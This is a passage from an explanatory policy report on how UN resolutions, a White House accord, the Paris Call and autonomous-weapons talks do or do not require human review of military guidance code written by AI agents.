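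The United Nations General Assembly can pass resolutions by majority vote, but they don't bind states. In resolution 79/239, passed in 2024, it affirmed that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI. That is broad enough to include an agent that writes guidance code for an army, but it adds no duty to review the agent's work. In resolution 80/57, on autonomous weapons, the Assembly noted the risk of proliferation to armed groups and reaffirmed that nobody may use a weapon that cannot comply with the law of war. In 2025, the committee that prepares these resolutions also considered one on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, which is about operation, not design.

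Other recent initiatives deal more with AI companies than with weapons. In September 2026 companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (*What's In A Name?*, 2026). Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Those auditors might examine how well a company blocks weapons work, but the reported commitments give them no role in checking the Pentagon's own code.

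Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Neither the United States nor China signed. Shared alerts could help if a widely used model repeatedly made the same dangerous mistake in guidance code, though militaries would probably keep such mistakes secret.

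Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026) reports that on 23 November UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework on AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. He had also wanted negotiations on autonomous weapons to begin in 2026, but members of the weapons convention had just declined to start them. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue both goals.

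The weapons talks are still the most likely place for a rule on design. Delegates could amend the December draft's clause on significant modifications to require that a person who understands each modification read it before use. But the clause would still apply only to weapons that select their own targets, so it would not cover a piloted drone even if nobody had read the drone's guidance code. Covering piloted drones would mean reopening a definition that delegates were still settling on the last day.
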